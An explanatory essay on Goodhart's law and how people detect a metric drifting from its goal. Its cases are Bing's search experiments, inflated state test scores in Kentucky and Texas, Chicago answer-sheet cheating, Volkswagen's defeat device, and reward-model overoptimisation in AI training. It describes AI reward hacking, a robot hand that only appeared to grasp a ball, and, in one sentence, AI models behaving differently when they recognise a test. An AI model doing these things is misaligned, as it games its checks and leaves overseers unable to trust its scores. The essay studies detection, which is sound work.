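# Can people detect that a metric has come apart from its goal while every dashboard shows improvement?

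## What it means for a metric to come apart from its goal

A metric is a number used to judge how well something is going. Most metrics stand in for something harder to measure. Schools report test scores because they cannot observe learning directly, and governments report GDP because they cannot observe welfare directly. When people or machines work to raise such a number, it can keep rising after the thing it stands for has stopped improving, or even while that thing gets worse. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call it reward hacking. It is hard to detect because people normally check for trouble by looking at the same numbers that are improving.

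### A bug that improved Bing's numbers

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had this problem in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug gave one group of users very poor search results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term targets, the company's share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so these increases would usually have been read as a large improvement.

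When search results are bad, people rephrase their queries and search again, which raises the query count. They also click on more advertisements, because the advertisements look more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more revenue for a while before customers go elsewhere.

To find a metric that would not reward a broken page, they split the monthly query count into three factors:

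distinct queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so users per month can't be used to compare the two versions. When search improves, queries per session should fall if anything, because people who find answers quickly search less, although a fall can also mean that they gave up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. The two factors that an experiment can change should therefore move in opposite directions, which the total number of queries doesn't show. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. The paper covers five such puzzles, each of which took several people weeks or months to explain.

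One weakness of sessions per user is that it reacts slowly. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that deliberately made a commercial search engine worse for 47 days in early 2011. About half of the 2.2 million users in the experiment got their results from an older, cruder ranking program. These users' sessions rose for the first three days, and the later drop took almost two weeks to reach statistical significance. Other measures changed immediately. Queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day, and fewer queries led to a click followed by more than 30 seconds on the page. The extra queries were an early sign of harm that a team watching only the query count would have recorded as growth, and Song and colleagues advise experimenters "not to celebrate too early".

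Both teams had a control group and knew that the change was for the worse, advantages that people watching a dashboard often lack.

### Goal, proxy and gap

The *goal* is what the people running a system want from it, whether or not they can measure it. For a search engine, the goal is roughly that people find what they are looking for. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal, and a *metric* is a proxy that someone reports or optimises. The *gap* is the difference between how well the system does on the proxy and how well it meets the goal. There is nearly always some gap, but it does little harm while the proxy and the goal move together. A *dashboard* is the set of aggregate metrics that the people in charge use to judge progress.

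*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system, or the people running it, select for a higher score on the proxy. A team that picks the page design with the most revenue from ten thousand options applies much more of it than a team that picks from two. Bing's bug was an accident, but a team that selected hard enough for queries and revenue would eventually have chosen something like it. Kohavi and colleagues likewise argue that if those short-term measurements matched the long-term goals, Bing would degrade its results on purpose.

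*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a small example of how pressure can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one. Neth supposes that two things, x and y, matter equally, so the true value of a situation is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Only x is measurable, so x becomes the metric. If both start at 3, the true value is 6. At first x can rise to about 3.6 without reducing y, which brings the true value to about 6.6. Beyond that, raising x requires lowering y. When x reaches 4, y is down to 2 and the true value is back at 6. When x reaches its maximum of about 4.25, y is zero, so the true value has fallen to 4.25 even though the metric rose throughout. If both start at 2, however, the same end point is a slight improvement on the original value of 4, so whether pushing a proxy to its limit does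 harm depends on how much of the unmeasured quantity there was to lose.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

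In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, so the winner's score overstates its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. In the *extremal* variant, selection leads to conditions nobody had observed when they chose the metric, and its old relationship to the goal fails there, as a wind gauge fails in winds stronger than it can register. In the *causal* variant, the people in charge change the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. In the *adversarial* variant, other people or agents respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. The usual example is a story, perhaps untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

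These mechanisms leave different evidence. A regressional gap may involve no faulty item, only results that look worse when someone measures them again. An extremal gap is most likely to be visible among the highest scorers. Asking how the number rose can be enough to reveal a causal gap, as it was at Bing. An adversarial gap is harder to detect because whoever is gaming the metric may have a reason to hide it.

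### How AI training applies pressure

Training an AI model applies a great deal of optimisation pressure. A *language model* is a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output, a *grader* scores it, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The grader can be a human rater, a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) or another model.

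Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect for every output, so developers often train a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It can then give any new answer a single score, and the language model trains on that score. The whole procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The training program usually maximises

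(reward model's score) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance compares the probabilities that the two models assign to text, and β sets how much the distance counts. The penalty is there to keep the model from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, point out that it registers how far a model has moved and not in which direction. A model can take up a flattering tone, for example, at very little cost in distance.

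The reward model is a proxy for raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what is good. Some developers replace the raters with an AI model, and the score then reflects that model's blind spots. For mathematics and programming, they can use automatic checkers, which leave less room for opinion but usually examine only the result, so a lucky guess earns the same score as a sound derivation.

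*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Wang and colleagues' explanation of why it grows during training resembles the extremal variant. In their account, higher scores go with better answers early on, but strong optimization pressure then leads the model to produce kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. Researchers have traced this rise and fall in answer quality in experiments.

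Three more terms are useful for discussing how people look for a gap between a metric and its goal. An *agent* is a model that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a web browser. A *transcript* is the full record of an agent's actions in a task, including its written reasoning if developers keep it. *Interpretability* covers methods that examine a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, rather than only its outputs.

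### Why more dashboards may not help

The obvious response to a doubtful metric is to add others. How much this helps depends on whether they go wrong together. Suppose that every metric has three parts:

metric = goal + shared error + own error

The parts vary independently of one another, each with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely a quantity spreads). The shared error is the same in every metric, while the own error differs from one to the next. Averaging k metrics reduces the own errors to a variance of 1/k but does nothing to the shared error. The average therefore has a variance of 2 + 1/k, and its correlation with the goal is

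1 / √(2 + 1/k)

This is 0.58 for one metric and 0.69 for ten, and adding more metrics never brings it above 0.71. A single measure that lacks the shared error but has an equally large error of its own also reaches 0.71.

Agreement among the metrics can also mislead. In this model, any two of them correlate at 0.67, which is more than either correlates with the goal, so someone who takes their agreement as confirmation will be too confident. If a team selects for a high average over ten metrics and the distributions are bell-shaped, slightly less than half of the gain in that average reflects improvement in the goal, and an equal amount comes from the shared error. A system that can raise the shared error directly could lift every metric without improving the goal. Bing's two metrics shared this kind of error, because queries and revenue both go up when people fail to find what they want.

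Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. A standard formula gives that smaller number as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of dependent sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the model above, ρ is 0.5, so ten metrics carry as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more metrics cannot raise that number above 2.

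*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to AI models that serve as judges. Nine models from seven developers decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like them could raise that to only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

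Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli included many items on which the human annotators disagreed. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. But a separate task, in which the judges chose the better of two answers, gave almost the same result, about two effective votes.

Neth notes that even a set of proxies may miss something important if nobody knows how to measure it.

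### What random inspection can find

People can also set the aggregate numbers aside and look at the outputs. Suppose that a share p of outputs is faulty, and that a reviewer recognises a share h of the faults on seeing them. A randomly chosen output then has a chance of ph of being both faulty and recognised. The chance that n such outputs reveal at least one fault is

1 − (1 − ph)^n

If 2% of outputs are faulty and a reviewer recognises every fault, checking 150 samples gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer recognises only one fault in five, the chance falls to about 45%.

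| Share faulty (p) | Share recognised (h) | Samples (n) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 150 | 95% |
| 2% | 20% | 150 | 45% |
| 2% | 20% | 750 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 150 | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 30,000 | 95% |

Veterinary scientists use the same formula to judge whether a region is free of a cattle disease, with the test's sensitivity in place of h. In a review of these methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The strength of the evidence from a clean sample depends heavily on h. Someone might initially think it equally likely that 2% of outputs are faulty and that none are. If a perfect reviewer then checks 150 outputs and finds no faults, that person should put the chance of a problem at about 5%. If the reviewer catches only one fault in five, the figure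 is still 35%.

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first misses. Two people who each catch 20% of faults, independently of each other, catch 36% between them, which raises the chance of finding at least one fault in 150 samples from 45% to 66%. If they miss the same faults, the chance stays at 45%. The share of faults a reviewer catches, h, can also fall when a system trains on reviewers' approval.

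Inspectors can do better than random sampling if they know where faults are likely. Meletis and colleagues describe this as risk-based sampling. If 10% of the outputs in a suspicious group are faulty, a reviewer who never misses a fault has a 96% chance of finding at least one in 30 samples from that group. The highest-scoring outputs are a natural place to start, given the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. But a sample chosen this way doesn't show how common the fault is overall.

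Even a good reviewer will miss a very rare fault if the sample is too small to contain it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the queries most likely to do so. This yielded usable forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Another approach is to train a second model to generate realistic transcripts that contain the behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline of sampling until real examples turn up and then training on those, which still requires finding the rare examples first.

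A metric that no longer tracks its goal is often easier to detect than this. If optimisation has changed most of a system's outputs, p is large, and a few dozen samples may be enough, provided that someone recognises what is wrong with them. In such cases, detection is most likely to fail because h is low.

### Whether every check is only another proxy

One objection is that people use proxies because they cannot measure the goal, so they cannot measure the gap between the proxy and the goal either. A reviewer's verdict or a second exam is just another imperfect proxy. Neth raises a related difficulty for the advice to stop optimising as soon as things get worse. People have to be able to tell when that happens, which is hard when value depends on things they cannot measure or when the harm comes late.

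An *independent measure* is a measurement of the goal that nobody optimises and whose errors differ from the proxy's. No check matches the goal exactly, but even an inaccurate one can be useful if it meets these conditions. In the model of shared error, suppose a check equals the goal plus an error with a variance of 4. Its correlation with the goal is only 0.45, lower than that of any single metric on the dashboard. But if the check is free of the shared error, adding it to the average of a very large dashboard, with a quarter of that average's weight, raises the correlation to about 0.75. Adding more metrics of the old kind could never raise it above 0.71. Repeating the check on new samples helps further because its random errors average out, unlike the shared error.

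Keeping a check free of optimisation takes some discipline. Wang and colleagues observe that developers often use the metrics they monitor during training to decide when to stop, or make them part of the score itself, which puts those metrics under optimisation pressure too. The same happens more gradually when a developer retrains a model until it passes an audit, since this selects partly for models that the audit wrongly passes.

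The objection still has some force. In the model, the goal and the shared error enter every metric in the same way, so people cannot separate them using the dashboard's numbers alone. They have to argue for a check's independence on the basis of how it works and who has an interest in its result. When a check and a metric disagree, the check may be wrong. Even if the goal really is getting worse, something other than the optimisation may be the cause, as Neth also points out. A control group can show whether the optimisation is responsible, but few people who rely on metrics have one.

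How well people detect a gap in practice is a matter for evidence from particular cases. Five questions bring out what is relevant in each:

1. What did the metric show?
2. What was the goal?
3. What revealed the gap?
4. How long did that take?
5. Did anyone act on it?

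## School tests and diesel cars: gains that an independent measure did not find

Two cases outside AI show what it takes to establish that a metric no longer tracks its goal: state school tests in the United States in the 1990s, and emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In both, researchers found the gap by measuring the same thing in a way nobody had prepared for.

### Checking one test against another

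During the 1990s, several US states began to reward or punish schools according to their students' scores on a state test. The scores were the metric, and the goal was for students to get better at reading, mathematics and other subjects. Scores soon rose, often quickly. *Score inflation* is the part of such a rise that doesn't reflect better knowledge of the subject.

Researchers estimate inflation with an *audit test*. This is a second test of the same subject that has no consequences for schools, so schools have no reason to prepare students for it. Because the two tests use different scales, researchers convert the rise on each into standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores spread:

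gain = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation

If students have become better readers, the gains on the two tests should be similar. If the gain on the state test is much larger, the difference is an estimate of the inflation.

The usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by a sample of schools. According to *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), NAEP suits this purpose because the people who administer it have no stake in the results and schools never receive their own scores. It can also cover much more of a subject than a test that every student takes in full, because each student answers only some of the questions. Its main drawback is that it doesn't test every subject or grade each year, so Klein and colleagues had to compare results four years apart.

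### Kentucky and Texas

In late 1997, scores on Kentucky's state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), rose in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, as White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*. A state official said, "We're real happy with the gains over the last five years." According to Education Week (1998), teachers across the state could share millions of dollars in bonuses if their schools improved enough, and schools that didn't could face outside intervention.

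In *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (RAND, 1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the rise in Kentucky's scores was real learning. Koretz later counted Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature. In *A Measured Approach* (2008), he reports that across studies of different places, some gains were three to five times as large as they should have been, and other large gains came with no meaningful improvement.

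Kentucky's students did improve somewhat. A comparison of 44 states, reported by Education Week (2000), put the state's average NAEP gain at 1.36 percentile points a year between 1990 and 1996. Its NAEP average in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But Lauress Wise pointed out that the 1998 average excluded 8.9% of the sampled students, compared with 3.9% in 1994. These students had disabilities or limited English, and excluding more of them can raise an average without anyone learning more. Wise estimated the effect using scores from KIRIS, the state test, which here served as a check on NAEP, the audit test.

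In Texas, students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Gains were so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared the fourth graders of 1998 with those of 1994. On TAAS, reading scores rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, similar to the national gains. For comparison, smaller classes in Tennessee raised third graders' reading scores by about 0.25.

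Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas's NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996 clearly exceeded the national gains, but the TAAS gains were even larger.

The two tests also gave different results on whether black and Hispanic students were catching up with white students. The state's education commissioner announced that Texas had been "able to close the gap in achievement". On NAEP, white fourth graders in 1998 were a standard deviation ahead of black fourth graders in reading, slightly more than in 1994. On TAAS, the difference was about half as large and shrinking. Anyone deciding where to send extra help would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests.

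A few months earlier, another RAND team had praised Texas for its NAEP results. The two reports are easier to reconcile than Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* suggested when it described them as in direct conflict. The earlier team compared states' progress on NAEP, and Texas ranked second with a gain of 2.01 percentile points a year. Klein and colleagues mainly asked whether the much larger gains on TAAS were believable. Texas could have improved more than most states and still have improved far less than TAAS indicated.

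Klein and colleagues became suspicious almost by accident. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, other tests that the researchers gave for a different project. The table shows how closely some of the results correlated, first across individual students and then across school averages.

| Results compared | Students | Schools |
|---|---|---|
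| Other mathematics test and other science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and other mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging over a school normally strengthens a correlation because individual students' good and bad days cancel out, and it did so for the researchers' own tests. But a school's average in TAAS mathematics barely correlated with its average on the other mathematics test, as one would expect if some schools prepared for TAAS much more than others. TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading agreed closely, so an official who checked one against the other would have been reassured even though both shared the same error. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues decline to generalise from them.

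### How honest teaching inflates a score

A test can include only a small part of a subject. Koretz gives the example of an employer who tests applicants' vocabularies with 40 well-chosen words. The test works because people who know more of those words usually know more words in general. If someone teaches all the applicants the 40 words just before the test, they will score highly because they really know the words. The employer will no longer be able to tell who has a large vocabulary, even though the test has no flaw and nobody cheated.

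The same thing can happen over a school year. Suppose that a subject has 100 equally important topics, that the state test keeps returning to the same 30, and that students have mastered half of each group. Teachers then move time to the tested topics. Mastery there rises to 80%, while mastery of the other 70 topics falls to 40%. Scores on the state test go from 50% to 80%, but students' mastery of the whole subject is

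0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%

An audit test that samples all 100 topics would show a gain of two points, compared with 30 on the state test. If mastery of the untested topics fell to 35% instead, students would know slightly less overall than before.

Koretz calls this shift of time *reallocation*. It can be useful when a test reveals a weakness that deserves more attention, but it inflates scores when the neglected material also matters. Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and mathematics in fifth, and Stecher and Barron (1999) found that teachers spent more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested. Differences in what children needed to know in those grades would not explain this.

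*Coaching* is different because it exploits details of the test. For instance, students may learn to eliminate wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, which raises their scores even on material they don't understand. Texas made coaching easier by publishing its questions after each test and using very similar ones the next year. Some schools hired outside contractors to help students prepare.

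### Could the two tests simply measure different things?

The most serious objection to audit tests is that no two tests cover exactly the same material. Texas designed TAAS around its own curriculum, and its schools may have taught that curriculum better without improving what NAEP measures. If so, the TAAS gains were real and NAEP was the wrong standard. Klein and colleagues quote the testing expert Robert Linn, who accepts that diverging trends do not prove that NAEP is right.

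In reply, they ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. The question is reasonable, but they didn't compare the content of the two tests in detail. Koretz gave a fuller answer in an interview with Eduwonkette, *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?* (2008). Even a test that matches the curriculum perfectly is a small sample of it, so schools can raise scores by neglecting the rest. KIRIS was based on Kentucky's own standards, and it produced some of the worst score inflation. Koretz adds that employers and universities won't rewrite their problems to resemble a state test, so a skill that students can use only on familiar questions is of little value to them.

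This answer works well against broad claims. The Texas commissioner spoke of achievement, and better achievement in reading should show up on another sound reading test. The answer is weaker when a state deliberately teaches something that NAEP leaves out. Someone would then need to compare the tests question by question to separate real gains from inflation. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, considered the methods for judging such gains to be poorly developed.

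Other differences between the tests matter less than they seem to. Students may not try hard on NAEP because their scores have no consequences for them, but this does not affect the gain if they make equally little effort every year. TAAS was probably too easy for some students, who could not score any higher, and this would have made its gains look smaller. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, attributes score inflation to lax test security rather than high stakes, but the scores were inflated under either explanation.

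Officials were slow to act on these findings. A draft report in early 1998 advised Kentucky's lawmakers to wait at least two years before paying the bonuses. Nationally, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 greatly expanded the use of test scores to judge schools and set a target of 100% proficiency by 2014. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommended redesigned tests, attainable targets, several measures and more room for professional judgment. In 2008 Koretz still regarded the failure to evaluate such systems as one of the biggest failures in recent education policy.

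### Cheating that showed in the answer sheets

An audit test can't distinguish narrow teaching from fraud. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for fraud in the answers that Chicago students gave to every question on a standard test between 1993 and 2000.

They looked for two signs that should occur together if a teacher or administrator had altered answer sheets. One was a strange pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions for many students, which leaves a block of identical answers. Altered sheets may also show students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The other sign was a large gain that didn't last, since the students hadn't learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt measured it as

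(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same students' gain next year)²

where a rank of 0 is the smallest gain among comparable classes and 1 is the largest. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, for a result of 1.15, because students keep much of what they have really learned.

Either sign can occur by chance, and in most classes the two were barely related. But among the classes with the most unusual answers, far more than expected also had a gain that vanished. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary school classes each year.

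They tested the method by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected six answers for half of a class, it detected the changes less than 60% of the time. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected them only 4% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which good teaching had produced the same six-question improvement.

In spring 2002, Chicago's school system let researchers retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The classes the researchers most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, compared with a citywide average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns had gained 20.6 points on the official exam and 21.1 on the retest. The school system used the results to begin disciplinary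 action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff.

The retest is strong evidence because it used the same kind of test, which removes the objection about content. That also means it could not have detected teaching to the test, since a class that had practised all year for that one exam would have kept its gain.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Repeating an official emissions test has a similar limitation. To certify a car for sale in the United States, testers run it on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, and measure its exhaust. The metric is the amount of pollution in this test, and the goal is clean air where people drive. For the diesel cars in this case, the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

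The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to know what diesel cars emitted on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University first heard about the project in November 2012 and received about $69,000 for it (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state regulator's laboratory.

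| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another maker's car | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route |

On the road, the first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it did in the laboratory. Cold engines usually pollute more, but they could not explain the difference, because the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines. None of the cars showed a fault code.

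The road tests established that there was a gap, but not what caused it. Thompson and colleagues didn't name the makers or allege cheating. They limited their conclusions to the three cars and looked for technical explanations, such as the periodic cleaning of the soot filter. Some of their data could have supported an innocent explanation. For example, on a drive of nearly 4,000 km, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

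The reason was a "defeat device", software that made the cars behave differently when it detected the conditions of an official test. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Repeating the official test could not have exposed the device. The laboratory results were consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.006 g/km over two runs of the first car and 0.002 g/km over three runs of the second. More runs would have made people more confident in a figure that didn't apply outside the laboratory.

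The US Environmental Protection Agency disclosed the violation in September 2015, and WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars. The first affected cars were from the 2009 model year, so the gap had lasted about six years. The university took 18 months from first contact to published report, and the disclosure came 16 months later. Most of the six years passed before anyone decided to take the measurement.

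Even cars without a defeat device can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. Diesel cars that met the limit in the laboratory emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit on the road, according to a study summarised by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. Dawid (2017), in *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually*, describes the same research as evidence that the tests were inadequate. As with school exams, results on a predictable test may not carry over to other conditions, and dishonesty can make the gap much larger.

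### Why the people in charge may not look

NAEP results were already public when Texas officials were celebrating their TAAS scores. People may neglect such evidence because of *surrogation*, in which managers start to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. A hospital director might begin by using short waiting times as a sign of good care and end up thinking that short waiting times are good care.

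*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports experiments on how managers make decisions when they have both a strategy to pursue and a measure of its success. The managers tended to favour whatever raised the measure, even where this worked against the strategy, and did so more strongly when their pay depended on it. Self-interest does not fully explain this, because the tendency continued after the experimenters removed the incentive, and also when they changed the pay so that pursuing the measure meant giving up money. Linking pay to several measures of the strategy, rather than one, reduced the extra effect of incentives.

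The three researchers suggest that people unknowingly replace a hard question, whether a strategy is working, with an easier one, whether a number has gone up. In a second study, they found that managers who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to this error, but that taking part in discussions about the strategy made no apparent difference. Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) later produced surrogation just by showing managers a measure, without any bonus. A dashboard may therefore encourage the error even if nobody's pay depends on it.

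These studies did not involve school officials, who may also have had political reasons to take good scores at face value. Still, someone who thinks of test scores as achievement has little reason to check whether the scores still reflect it.

Kentucky's teachers, who saw the students as well as the scores, credited the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reported this survey finding two years before Koretz and Barron published their study of whether the gains were real.

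## Experiments that measure the proxy and the goal side by side

In the Texas and Volkswagen cases, researchers compared the metric with an independent measure only after the gap had existed for years. In an experiment, researchers can define the goal and measure it throughout, while a system trains on a proxy. They can see when the two diverge, and whether they could have detected this from any signal that doesn't depend on the goal. Two studies from 2022 did this in detail. The models they used are now several generations old, but later work has confirmed much of what they found.

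### A large reward model in place of the goal

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They defined the goal as this model's score. They used it to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which had no influence on the optimisation.

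They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. The other was *best-of-n selection*, in which the unchanged model writes n answers to each question and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more pressure.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers averaged over many.

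To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / starting probability of that answer)

The average is over answers from the optimised system. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The AI developer OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, gives a simple case in a post on Goodhart's law. If someone keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. Restricting a model to a set that it originally hit 1% of the time therefore costs 4.6 nats. For best-of-n selection, the formula is

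KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This grows slowly. It is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score followed two simple curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's score is zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors later dominate. The researchers attribute b mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

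### Finding the peak

Suppose, for illustration, that the gold score under best-of-n selection has a = 1 and b = 0.25. The slope of its curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b) = 2, so the score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n = 147. The proxy score roughly follows a curve of the same form with a much smaller b, so suppose it has a = 1.2 and b = 0.05.

| Answers per question (n) | KL (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
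|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.62 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.30 | 0.66 |

Between n = 147 and n = 60,000, the proxy score rises by half while the gold score falls by a third. At n = 60,000, the answers are worse than at n = 10. The proxy's curve doesn't bend or flatten where the gold score peaks, so a team that saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop there.

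For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline or made it milder. Developers usually penalize distance in the reward, but at any given distance the gold score was about the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

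### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model imitates human raters, who can be wrong about what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball, which satisfied the people judging it. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its raters, but not the gap between the raters and the real goal. The second gap appears even in the riddle, where the proxy picked an answer about potholes at n = 30,000 and the gold model scored it above "A sponge".

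The gold model and the proxies also had the same basic design, so they may have shared errors, which would make the measured gap too small. The language models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers expected that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies. They addressed a question that the earlier study had left without a clear answer, which is how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In their theory, the gain in gold score cannot exceed

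σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation can add little and may do harm. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

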